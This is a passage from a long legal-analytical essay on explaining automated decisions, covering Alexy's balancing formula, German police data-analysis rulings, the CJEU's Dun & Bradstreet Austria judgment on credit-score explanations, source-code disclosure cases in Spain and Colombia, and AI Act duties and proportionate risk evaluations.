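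The court was firmer about analysis before any identifiable danger exists. A legislature that allows such analysis must limit the data and methods, and its statute must explicitly rule out self-learning systems. Even an excellent explanation of a self-learning model would therefore not permit the police to use it for this purpose. Once there is an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, the judgment leaves room for self-learning systems with special safeguards, and the quality of the explanation could matter a great deal.

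### New police laws and complaints since 2023

Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes the wave of new federal and state laws on police data analysis that followed the judgment. He notes that the court did not reject such analysis altogether, just as it had not rejected outright the powers at issue in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the security authorities' information powers. It asked legislatures to make the interference proportionate.

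In its judgment, the court explained in detail how legislatures could control the severity of the interference, especially through the choice of datasets. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have used these options so little. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, adds that the constitutional limits are still unsettled in many respects.

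The court will have a chance to clarify which safeguards make up for reduced scrutiny. Franziska Görlitz is a lawyer at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation involved in the original case. In the interview *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), she says that the GFF filed a second complaint against Hesse in 2024 because it thought the amended law still fell short. She says it filed another against Bavaria in 2025. A complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia ended when the state changed its law in early 2026. The Hesse law was still before the court in December 2026. Unlike in 2023, the judges might have to settle the question of safeguards, if the complainants raise it properly this time.

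### Counting opacity twice

In the formula, a judge who follows the German court raises I₁ when nobody can scrutinise the system, and one who follows the second law lowers R₂ when the deployer cannot prove its premises. In the earlier example, with a moderate interference, a serious aim and reliable premises, W was 1/2. If the judge regrades the interference as serious, W rises to 4/4 = 1. If the judge instead downgrades the premises to plausible, W rises to 2/2 = 1. Either change alone produces a tie, but both together raise W to 4/2 = 2, and the deployer loses.

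The deployer could complain that the judge has counted one defect twice, and sometimes that would be fair. If the only problem is that nobody knows the error rate among older recipients, a judge should not raise I₁ for possible errors and then lower R₂ because of the same missing figure.

But opacity can cause two separate problems. A person who cannot contest a decision has lost something even if the model works perfectly. The aim also has less support if nobody can show that the model works, whether or not the people affected can contest the result. If the deployer had published good outcome data, the complaint would be weaker, because the judge would have no reason to lower R₂ on that ground. The difficulty of contesting a flag would still count, but only once, as harm.

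### Whether rights and benefits share a scale

The legal scholars Stavros Tsakyrakis, Grégoire Webber and Francisco Urbina make a more basic objection to balancing. They argue that rights and public benefits share no scale, so a judge cannot find that one outweighs the other. The city's model recovers €1 million and sends caseworkers to 4,000 people who were paid correctly. Euros and intrusions have no common unit, and multiplying numbers does not create one. Tsakyrakis adds that the language of weighing hides the moral question of whether the state may treat people in this way. Urbina considers whether judges could reason morally without measuring, but objects that the test would then give them very little guidance.

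Alexy replies that judges compare how important each of the two things is from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the things directly. He thinks a shared point of view and a rough scale, such as light, moderate and serious, are enough to make the two sides comparable. People disagree about what the constitution requires, but they can give reasons for their gradings and criticise each other's. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* gives a similar answer to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who objected that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their normative force.

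The reply is convincing in extreme cases but much less so in the middle. Alexy imagines life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, a punishment anyone can see is out of proportion without a common unit. But calling the scale "importance for the constitution" does not help a judge decide where €1 million belongs on it. Alexy concedes that it is often difficult to distinguish light, moderate and serious, and that in some cases it seems impossible even to tell light from serious. The critics can fairly say that the disagreement has moved from the comparison to the grading.

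Another reply is that judges have no better method. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, agrees with Niels Petersen that the critique of balancing would have practical force only if there were convincing alternatives. That is a good reason for judges to keep balancing, but it does not show that their comparisons are sound. Sometimes there is an alternative. Once the German court has classified a method of analysis as serious, the police need an identifiable danger, and a judge can check for one without weighing interests. The court balanced those interests once, when it set the threshold for all later cases.

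The objection also weakens the second law less than the first. A judge who requires better evidence for graver interferences has to rank interferences against each other, but does not have to compare them with euros. Courts already do something similar when they require stronger proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil debt. Someone who rejects balancing altogether could therefore still accept that a prison needs better evidence about its model than a benefits office.

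### What the formula can predict

The formula predicts results only as well as someone can predict the gradings. In the German coronavirus case, the court treated the intrusion on family life as serious, the danger to life as serious, and the forecast as tenable, which corresponds roughly to "plausible". With equal abstract weights, W is 4 / (4 · 1/2) = 2, and the restrictions should have failed. The court upheld them. To fit the result, one has to give life a greater abstract weight than family life:

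(4 · 2 · 1) / (4 · 4 · 1/2) = 8/8 = 1

This is a tie, so it falls within parliament's discretion. The higher weight for life is reasonable, but someone who did not know the result might not have chosen it.

Alexy also works backwards from results to gradings. When the German court upheld the ban on cannabis, it accepted that the legislature's factual assumptions were uncertain but maintainable, so R₂ was 1/2. Even if the ban's aim was of the greatest importance, the ban could then stand only if it interfered moderately or lightly with liberty. Alexy infers that the court must have assumed this, although it did not grade the interference in those terms.

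The method gives a less definite answer for SyRI. Suppose that fighting fraud was an aim of serious importance and the abstract weights were equal. The State lost, so W was above 1. The judges might have regarded the interference as moderate and the premises as no better than "not evidently false", or the interference as serious and the premises as at best plausible. Either combination fits the judgment, which found a "significant effect" on private life and did not grade the premises.

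The results also depend on the choice of numbers. Alexy uses 1, 2 and 4 because he thinks the power of a right grows more than proportionally as the interference becomes graver. If a serious loss counted as 3 instead of 4, the earlier tie at R₂ = 1/2 would become (2 · 2 · 1) / (3 · 2 · 1/2) = 4/3, and the right would prevail. Whether a deployer wins or loses should not depend on which of these two numbers is used.

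Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, argues that Alexy's theory does not control the judge's power to assign weights. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* recounts legal scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's warning that such powers would turn judges into "judge-kings" who displace parliament. According to *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, the theory does not represent how the German court applies the proportionality test, so the formula may be a poor guide to that court's decisions.

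Alexy writes that the formula's real premises are judgments about interference, importance and reliability, and that the numbers illustrate how those judgments fit together. Used this way, the formula helps to order an argument. Each side has to state six gradings and give reasons for them, and the losing party can see which grading to attack on appeal.

It can also show whether a dispute about explanations could affect the outcome. Suppose the city automatically stopped payments to everyone the model flagged. That would be a serious interference for a moderate aim, so W would be 4/2 = 2 even if every premise about the benefits were reliable. Better evidence of those benefits, from an explanation method or anything else, could not make the policy proportionate. If the city only asked for payslips, W would be 1/2 with reliable premises, 1 with plausible ones and 2 with premises that were merely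 not evidently false. The outcome would then depend on the evidence, so the city would have good reason to collect it before anyone sued.

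## What the affected person must be told and what may stay secret

A city or credit agency may have enough evidence about its model to satisfy a judge but still refuse to explain its decision to the affected person. In the EU, the rules on such refusals come mainly from data protection law, and the leading case concerns a phone contract for €10 a month.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court and invoked trade secrets. It had given her a score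 and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her application on the ground that the company had already met its duty. CK then sued the city, and the Administrative Court of Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company still owed her. The expert's minimum list had four items:

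- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

With all four, CK could have recalculated the score herself. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether the explanation was true.

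There was good reason to want a check, because the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal of her phone contract had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of the good score would not have told her why she was refused.

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), more than five years after CK's first victory.

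### Why the credit agency has to answer

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" at least where a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The phone operator turned CK away, so Dun & Bradstreet had not made a decision in the ordinary sense.

The CJEU had dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. The court held that the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest* (Warthon, 2024) explains the reasoning. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, which it generally does not have the information to give. The agency has that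 information but could reply that it had made no decision.

The SCHUFA judgment also settled that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle. Some scholars had read it as a right that people had to invoke, according to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026). A company may now make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Mike concludes from national cases that a company does not escape Article 22 by having an employee approve the output if the employee has no criteria for judging it or no authority to depart from it.

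### What the company has to explain

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court started with the word "meaningful", which differs across translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word means useful and the Spanish word means significant, while the English and German words can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

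It then used the purpose of the right to determine what the explanation must contain. Article 22(3) lets a person express her point of view and contest the decision, and she cannot do so properly without understanding the reasons for it. A company does not comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. But it cannot refuse to explain a decision because its model is too complicated. A company that chooses a model it cannot explain therefore takes a legal risk, at least where the model alone decides.

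The English text of the judgment requires an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but its wording fits the ruling better, since a list of inputs would hardly explain a procedure. The Swedish data protection authority had already taken a similar view of the duty to inform customers in advance. Mike reports that it fined the bank Klarna in 2022, partly because the bank's privacy notice listed types of data without stating which circumstances always led to a refusal.

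For profiling like CK's, the court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. The Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, she might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. This was a suggestion to a national judge about one kind of case, and whether such explanations help people challenge decisions is an empirical question.

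The test of purpose can also require more than a counterfactual. If CK thinks the company has her old address, she needs a copy of her data, which another part of Article 15 already guarantees. But if she suspects that the company marked her down for her sex or her neighbourhood, she needs to know whether those factors counted and how heavily. The statement about two more years at her address could be true without helping her make that complaint. The judges did not draw this distinction, but it follows from their view that the explanation must enable her to contest the decision.

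The words "actually applied" matter for post-hoc explanations because a company that passes on a plausible but unfaithful one has not explained the procedure it applied. The court did not discuss explanation methods or use the term faithfulness, but its wording seems to make faithfulness a legal requirement.

The court applied the same idea to the two conflicting results. If Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK the credit profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could demand it because it is her personal data. If the two results really differed, the company also had to explain the procedure that produced the result that led to the refusal.

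### Who decides about trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. A member state "cannot definitively prescribe the result" of that weighing. French law bars an authority from deciding by an algorithm alone if it has to keep the algorithm secret. This rule is probably still valid, because it limits the use of the algorithm rather than the person's access.

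The judgment refers to proportionality but gives little guidance on applying it. The expert's list is a good test case. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. CK's own date of birth and address are plainly not the company's secret. The values the company gave her for each factor would be worth little to a competitor, who would need thousands of such records to reconstruct the model. The intervals come closer to being a trade secret, and the formula comes closest.

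A judge could therefore release the first and third items almost automatically and concentrate on the other two. For those, the necessity step suggests looking for an option between full disclosure and none. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets judges restrict access to documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each party and their lawyers. The CJEU did not prescribe this arrangement for requests like CK's, but a judge who considered it would struggle to justify withholding the formula from CK's lawyer as well as from the public.

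The expert's list of other customers' scores also raises a privacy problem. The Vienna court had asked whether Dun & Bradstreet could show such data only to the authority or the judge. The CJEU ruled that it could, and that the judge could pass some of the data on to CK. In many cases, the affected person will therefore have to trust that someone else has checked whether the explanation is true.

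### The criticism of the judgment

*Dun & Bradstreet*, an article whose subtitle calls the ruling "a pyrrhic victory for the contestation of AI", accepts that the ruling strengthens people's ability to assess AI systems in some ways but argues that it weakens that ability in others. Its two main objections are that the court excluded the disclosure of in-depth technical information and introduced a burdensome balancing procedure.

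Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, develop the first objection. A customer may not understand a formula, but an expert could simplify it for her, and a court that denies her the formula also denies it to the expert. They also see a danger in counterfactual explanations, because many different changes would usually have reversed a decision. CK might have passed with one credit card fewer, or at a different address, or as a man. If only the company has access to the model, it can choose the most harmless of these changes, and nobody outside could easily tell what it had left out. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, inspect the model and produce standardised explanations.

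The critics read the judgment's position on the formula more strictly than its wording requires. The judges held that the "mere communication" of a formula is not a sufficient explanation, but they did not rule out giving a person the formula along with an explanation she can understand. They also quoted guidelines under which companies do "not necessarily" have to disclose the full algorithm. The procedure they created puts disputed information in front of a judge, who can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. Still, a company can cite the judgment to justify a short, simple explanation, and a customer who wants more will have to argue for it.

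The objection to the procedure is stronger, because few people would litigate over a phone contract for as long as CK did. She won before the data protection authority and again before the Federal Administrative Court, and after the ruling in Luxembourg her case still went back to Vienna for more weighing. The company can raise the same secret against every customer who asks, and an authority or court has to weigh it afresh each time. A good argument for a public intermediary is that it would examine the model once for everyone, but the GDPR does not set one up for this purpose.

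### Gaming and administrative burden

Public authorities more often argue that people who know how a system works will evade it, or that answering every request would take too much staff time. Warthon, writing five months before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, accepts that secrecy on either ground can serve a legitimate public interest, but she thinks the authority has to prove that it does.

An authority also needs a statute to withhold information, because Article 23 of the GDPR permits restrictions on access only through a legislative measure that respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate. If the benefits office had no such law and answered a request covered by Article 15(1)(h) by saying its criteria were confidential, it would probably lose before a court weighed secrecy against the person's interest in access.

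With a statute, the strength of the gaming argument depends on the factor. Warthon gives the example of protesters who learn how face recognition works and defeat it with masks or make-up. In the benefits example, suppose the model relies on three things:

| Factor | What a recipient could do if she knew | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | Nothing | None |
| Late reports of income | Report on time, which prevents overpayments | Weak |
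| Frequent changes of phone number | Keep the same number and go on hiding income | Fairly strong |

The city might use a general claim that disclosure invites gaming to withhold all three factors, but that claim would justify withholding only one. The city could also object that recipients might pool what they learn. If it sent each of the 5,000 people it checks the points for every factor, a few dozen letters might reveal most of the scorecard. That is a reason to leave out the exact points and tell each person only which factors mattered most, rather than tell her nothing.

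Warthon cites Cofone and Strandburg's warning that some officials may want secrecy to hide a badly designed system. She therefore proposes that an authority withholding the system's logic should have to show what it did about possible bias and errors in the design. She also suggests trusted intermediaries or confidentiality agreements as milder alternatives to refusing all disclosure.

The burden argument is weaker, though the GDPR does let an authority charge for or refuse requests that it can prove are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Warthon notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, does not accept a financial burden on public budgets as a sufficient reason to restrict rights. If all 5,000 people asked the city for an explanation and each answer took half an hour, the work would take 2,500 hours a year, or about one and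 a half full-time jobs. For a programme that recovers €1 million, this is not excessive. Answers might take longer with a more complex model, but Warthon agrees with the legal scholar Mahieu that complexity alone cannot justify a restriction.

Some authorities cannot explain a past decision because they have deleted what they would need to explain it. In the *Rijkeboer* case, a man asked the city of Rotterdam who had received his data over the previous two years, but the city had kept those records for only one. The CJEU found that this did not strike a fair balance, because the city had kept the basic data for much longer. The court would have accepted the shorter period if longer storage had been an excessive burden. A city that replaced its model every month and kept no old versions would be in a similar position when someone asked about a decision from last year. Storing a dozen copies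 of a model costs very little, so the city would struggle to show that the burden was excessive.

The authority may also be unable to explain because it never had the information. Article 15 binds the organisation that controls the processing, so a provider that only sells the software usually has no duty under it to the affected person. Warthon doubts that contracts solve this, because public buyers often have to accept a large provider's terms. The city can still be liable for the missing explanation, which gives it a strong reason to settle access to the information before it buys the software.

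### Two judgments on source code

In 2025, courts in Spain and Colombia considered whether the public may see the program itself. Both cases arose under laws on access to public information, so neither applicant had to show that a decision had harmed them.

In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, ruled on BOSCO, a government program that determines who qualifies for an electricity discount for vulnerable consumers. An electricity supplier enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a green or a red flag. Applicants with a red flag are refused the discount, usually without being given reasons. The watchdog foundation Civio said it had found errors, including refusals to widows, and asked for the source code. In 2019, Spain's transparency council gave Civio the technical specification and the test results but not the code, and two courts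 agreed with that decision.

The Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code. It accepted that the state held copyright in the program. But copyright mainly rewards authors and protects their investment, and the court thought this purpose mattered much less when the state had written the program to carry out a public task. Conditions such as a confidentiality undertaking or a ban on sharing the code could reduce the remaining risk.

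The government's security argument rested partly on a report by the National Cryptologic Centre, which found that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe. The judges reasoned that if a risk common to every program were enough to justify withholding its source code, nobody could ever obtain any, and the law's requirement to weigh interests would mean nothing. They criticised the lower court for omitting the proportionality assessment. They also noted that outside scrutiny can uncover weaknesses, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid tracing app.

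The court held that a functional explanation of BOSCO was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether the program followed the legal conditions for the discount. This is compatible with the CJEU's view that a formula is not a sufficient explanation, because in both cases the purpose of the disclosure determined its content. CK needed to understand one decision about herself, while Civio wanted to test a program that decides about everyone and could find people to read the code. Freedom-of-information law therefore gives experts some of the access that Langenbucher and Bauer find missing from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, though generally not to a private company's model.

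The reasoning would be harder to apply to the benefits office's opaque model. BOSCO's programmers had translated published rules into code, so a reader can compare the two. A trained model's source code shows how the software calculates, but the patterns it learned from data are stored in millions of numbers that nobody can compare with a statute. For Civio to make an equivalent check, a court would have to order the city to release the trained model or let experts test it. The copyright argument would also be weaker if a private provider had built the model to sell it. The judges also relied on BOSCO's code containing no personal data, whereas a trained model can sometimes reveal information about the people in its training data.

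The Colombian case concerned CoronApp, a government app for tracking the pandemic that collected health data from millions of people. Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked for its source code in August 2020. The National Digital Agency refused, citing users' privacy and ongoing changes to the app. The National Institute of Health later added that there could be no final version until the pandemic ended. Two courts accepted the refusal, partly because the matter was technical and called for caution.

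In *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), Colombia's Constitutional Court found that the refusal had violated his right of access to public information. It applied a statutory harm test that resembles a proportionality test with the burden of proof on the state. An authority that withholds information must show that it has a legitimate aim, that one of the listed exceptions applies, that disclosure would cause "present, probable and specific" harm, and that this harm outweighs the public interest in access. The agencies had not shown this. They could have protected the users' data by keeping it separate from the code, behind passwords and other access controls. The court also criticised the lower judges for resolving technical doubts in favour of secrecy. It ordered disclosure of the code long after the emergency had ended, according to the law firm OlarteMoure in *Algorithmic transparency*.

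The Corte Constitucional accepted that a meaningful explanation can sometimes be more appropriate than source code, because publishing the code may endanger national security or business secrets. It asked authorities to choose whatever gives the most access without disproportionate harm to other interests. It also ordered national standards, which were issued by two bodies, one of them the Procuraduría, the inspector general's office that had defended the refusal in this case. The *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025) let an authority answer a request with either the code or an explanation of it, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. If authorities treat this as a free choice, they will usually pick the explanation and disclose less than the judgment's principle of maximum disclosure requires.

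### The three explanation rights in EU law

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act and Article 18(8) of its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive add rights to an explanation. These rights differ from the GDPR's most in how automated a decision must be for them to apply.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation required | At least decisions "based solely on automated processing" | A decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system | A credit assessment that "involves the use of automated processing" of personal data |
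| Effect required | Legal or similarly significant | The same, if the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | None beyond the assessment |
| Who must explain | The controller of the data, which can be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
| What they must explain | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |

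Suppose a loan officer looks at a credit score, talks to the applicant and refuses the loan after careful thought. The GDPR right probably does not apply, because a person made the decision. National courts disagree about whether Article 15(1)(h) reaches beyond fully automated decisions, as Mike reports from Metikoš and Ausloos (2024), *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*. The directive clearly covers the case, because the assessment involved automated processing, and it also lets the applicant state her view and ask for a review. Article 86 of the AI Act covers it too, because credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, but only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right.

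The directive would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract, under which the customer pays for the service as she receives it, is not a credit agreement. The directive also places the duty to explain on the lender, as Article 86 places it on the deployer, so the problem in the SCHUFA case can return. A lender that buys a score may not know how the agency calculated it. If the lender refuses an applicant mainly because of that score, she can still turn to the agency under the GDPR, but if the loan officer gave the score little weight, the applicant may have nobody to ask who knows how it was calculated.

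The case of the recipient whom the city's opaque model selects for a check is less clear. A request for payslips is an inconvenience and may not affect her significantly enough to meet the threshold in either the GDPR or the AI Act. Mike would not treat a single selection as significant, but would treat a flag as significant if it changes a person's standing in a system and affects later decisions about her. On that view, she would have a better claim if the city kept her score and consulted it when she next applied for something.

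If the caseworker then stops her benefit, the effect is clearly significant. If the caseworker made a real decision, the GDPR right does not apply, and she must rely on Article 86 of the AI Act once the Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. The city could tell her that the model selected her file and that her payslips show she earned more than the limit. This would give the system's role and the main element of the decision, but not why the model selected her. Metikoš and Ausloos expect the GDPR cases to help decide whether such an explanation is enough, and according to the AI Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. If she only disputes her income, it is enough. But if she believes the model picked her because of her origin, a court that followed *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would have good reason to require the factors behind the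 selection as well.

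## How much evidence statutes and regulators may demand

Every right to an explanation imposes a duty on someone else. A lender has to pay someone to work out what its model did, and a provider may have to disclose files it would rather keep confidential. When the state imposes such a duty on a company, the duty must itself be suitable, necessary and balanced.

The CJEU has already applied the proportionality test to technical duties. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, a 2020 paper from the engineering school Télécom Paris, describes a case about a demand that a hosting company detect and block pirated content at its own expense. The demand had to pass the test because it interfered with the company's freedom to conduct a business. The court also struck down a directive that made telecom companies store traffic data for up to two years, because the storage interfered too much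 with their customers' privacy. That ruling matters for AI decisions because a duty to keep evidence can also intrude on the privacy of the people it is meant to protect. The logs that would let an expert reconstruct one decision hold personal data about everyone the system scored.

Companies that challenge such duties have a harder task than people who challenge a serious intrusion on private life. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes an EU rule under which a measure fails the last step of the proportionality test only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. Regulators also have some discretion when the answer depends on a complex technical assessment. A benefits office is in an even weaker position than a company, because a public authority can hardly invoke the freedom to conduct a business. However,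 EU legislation must be proportionate whoever bears the burden.

### The costs and benefits of explanations

The Télécom Paris researchers made an early attempt to determine how much explanation a law should require. They proposed starting with the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws apply, and whether the operator needs explanations for its own purposes. The next steps are to examine the available techniques and choose the explanation whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. The benefits of explanation rise with the potential harm, so a system that could kill someone justifies far more expense than one that recommends a television series.

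*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* lists seven costs. An explanation takes work to design, may require a less accurate model, and may depend on logs that are expensive to store. It can expose trade secrets, help fraudsters or conflict with other policies, tie the decision-maker to the same rule in future cases, and delay new products. The researchers illustrate the loss of accuracy with money laundering. They cite estimates that criminal transfers make up 1–2% of world GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of them, and they report that banks gave explainability as one reason for not using better detection models.

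Probably not all seven are costs when the decision-maker is a public authority. A benefits office that explains its rule has to apply the same rule to the next person, but equal treatment already requires that. Cost-benefit analysis also adds up gains and losses across society, so it could reject an explanation whose costs exceed its benefits, even if one person then has no way to contest a decision. The right to an effective remedy does not permit that. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore more useful for deciding how much evidence to require above the legal minimum than for setting the minimum.

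### A method for AI risk evaluations

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate whether their models pose systemic risks. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, held workshops on how much testing a regulator may demand. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the Office but write in a personal capacity, turned the results into a method that follows the steps of the proportionality test.

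An evaluation is suitable if it gives at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. The paper proposes four criteria for judging this:

- A realistic evaluation reflects the conditions in which people will use the model, such as noisy inputs and incomplete information.
- A sensitive evaluation registers meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
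- A specific evaluation tests something that lies on the path from the model to the harm in question.
- A rigorous evaluation is valid and reliable as a measurement.

At the necessity step, the regulator compares evaluations with each other. The burden of an evaluation includes the money, computing and staff time it takes to develop and run, and also how far it intrudes on the provider's business, its model or its users. If E is the information an evaluation *e* provides and B is its burden, then *e* is necessary for its level of information as long as no other evaluation *e′* has

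E(*e′*) ≥ E(*e*) and B(*e′*) < B(*e*).

The evaluations that pass form a Pareto frontier, along which a regulator can get more information only by imposing a greater burden. Balancing then means choosing a point on the frontier based on how dangerous the model seems, how certain that estimate is, and how much burden the provider can bear. The paper recommends starting with the least burdensome tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are alarming or inconclusive.

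A short case study applies this to the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the least burdensome of its three tests, because it shows the model the section of code containing an artificial flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in reality, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most weaknesses and appears to be the most burdensome. A regulator might require the least burdensome test from everyone and the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

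All three tests pass the necessity step, which shows a limit of the evaluation method. The necessity step can eliminate the city's opaque model when a recipient points to the 12-factor scorecard, but in the evaluation method it removes only plainly wasteful options, so the outcome depends almost entirely on balancing. Information about a risk also has several dimensions, and a test that beats its rivals on any one of them is hard to eliminate. The case study gives no figures for burden or information, and the paper lists how much information is enough and when two evaluations count as equally effective as open research questions.

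### Three kinds of interpretability evidence

Mougan and colleagues discuss tests of what models can do, but not explanations of how models work. Applying their method to interpretability evidence goes beyond the paper, but the steps still apply fairly well.

Suppose a regulator suspects that the benefits office's opaque model uses other facts as a stand-in for ethnic origin. The regulator could require documentation of the model's data, design and test results, require post-hoc explanations of its scores, or send in independent experts with full access to the model.

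Sensitivity is probably the hardest criterion to meet, because the evidence has to look different if the model has the fault. A provider's statement that it tested for bias may read the same either way. Engineers could measure sensitivity by planting the fault themselves. They would train 20 copies of the model to rely on a stand-in for origin and 20 copies not to, and reviewers who did not know which was which would try to identify the faulty ones from each kind of evidence. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

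| Evidence | Burden in staff days | Planted faults found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 10 | 4 |
| Feature attributions for a sample of recipients | 15 | 9 |
| Feature attributions for all 5,000 people selected | 40 | 10 |
| Expert access, short review | 30 | 15 |
| Expert access, long review | 150 | 17 |

If the regulator set the minimum at 8, documentation alone would be unsuitable. Attributions for all 5,000 people would fail the necessity step, because the short expert review finds more faults with less work. The remaining options are the sample of attributions, the short review and the long review. The short review takes 15 more days than the sample and finds six more faults, while the long review takes another 120 days and finds only two more. The short review looks sensible for a programme that asks people for payslips, but the long one might be sensible for a tool that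 helps to keep people in prison.

A regulator would also have to consider two things that the table leaves out. The first is false alarms on the 20 copies without planted faults, because reviewers who called every model faulty would find all 20 planted faults. The second is intrusiveness, which staff days do not measure. Experts with full access may see trade secrets and recipients' files, so a provider could argue that even a short review is more burdensome than 5,000 attributions. Confidentiality agreements would address part of that argument.

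The paper also considers how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted", which matters a great deal for interpretability. A company can explain a 12-factor scorecard at almost no cost, so one that chose a neural network for the same task created most of the expense of explaining it and has a weaker claim to relief. This is consistent with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the CJEU refused to accept the complexity of a company's model as an excuse.

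The advice to begin with cheap tests works less well for interpretability. A model that cannot complete an easy hacking task will probably fail a hard one too, so a cheap test can clear it. Documentation can reveal a problem, for example by listing nationality among the inputs, but finding no problem in the documentation does not show that an opaque model is free of one. The regulator should therefore not stop there unless the documentation sets out a model that people can follow, as it could for a scorecard. High stakes, unequal results between groups or a well-founded complaint would be a better basis for deciding whether to move up to expert access.

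### What the AI Act fixes in advance

Legislatures seldom leave all this to regulators. Five articles of the AI Act set out the main duties for the systems it classifies as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Technical documentation from which authorities can assess compliance |
| 13 | Provider | Enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", with instructions for use |
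| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, logs, and notice to the people affected |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before use |

None of these articles specifies an explanation method or how faithful an explanation must be. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, concludes that good documentation of a system's characteristics, performance and limits will generally satisfy Article 13. He would require interpretable models or post-hoc explanations only where analysis of a particular field, such as credit or policing, shows that they are feasible and reduce the risk. Where they are not, he suggests that reporting the system's uncertainty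 about an output may protect people better. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include technology companies, and Amazon and Microsoft were among those that gave the project support or input. His reading is still plausible, because Article 13 requires only that the system be "sufficiently transparent".

A caseworker may see only that a recipient scored 0.83. If the model's instructions report its accuracy, she would know how often such scores are right, but not what to look for in the recipient's file or when to distrust the score. Her oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act would then amount to little more than knowing the average error rate.

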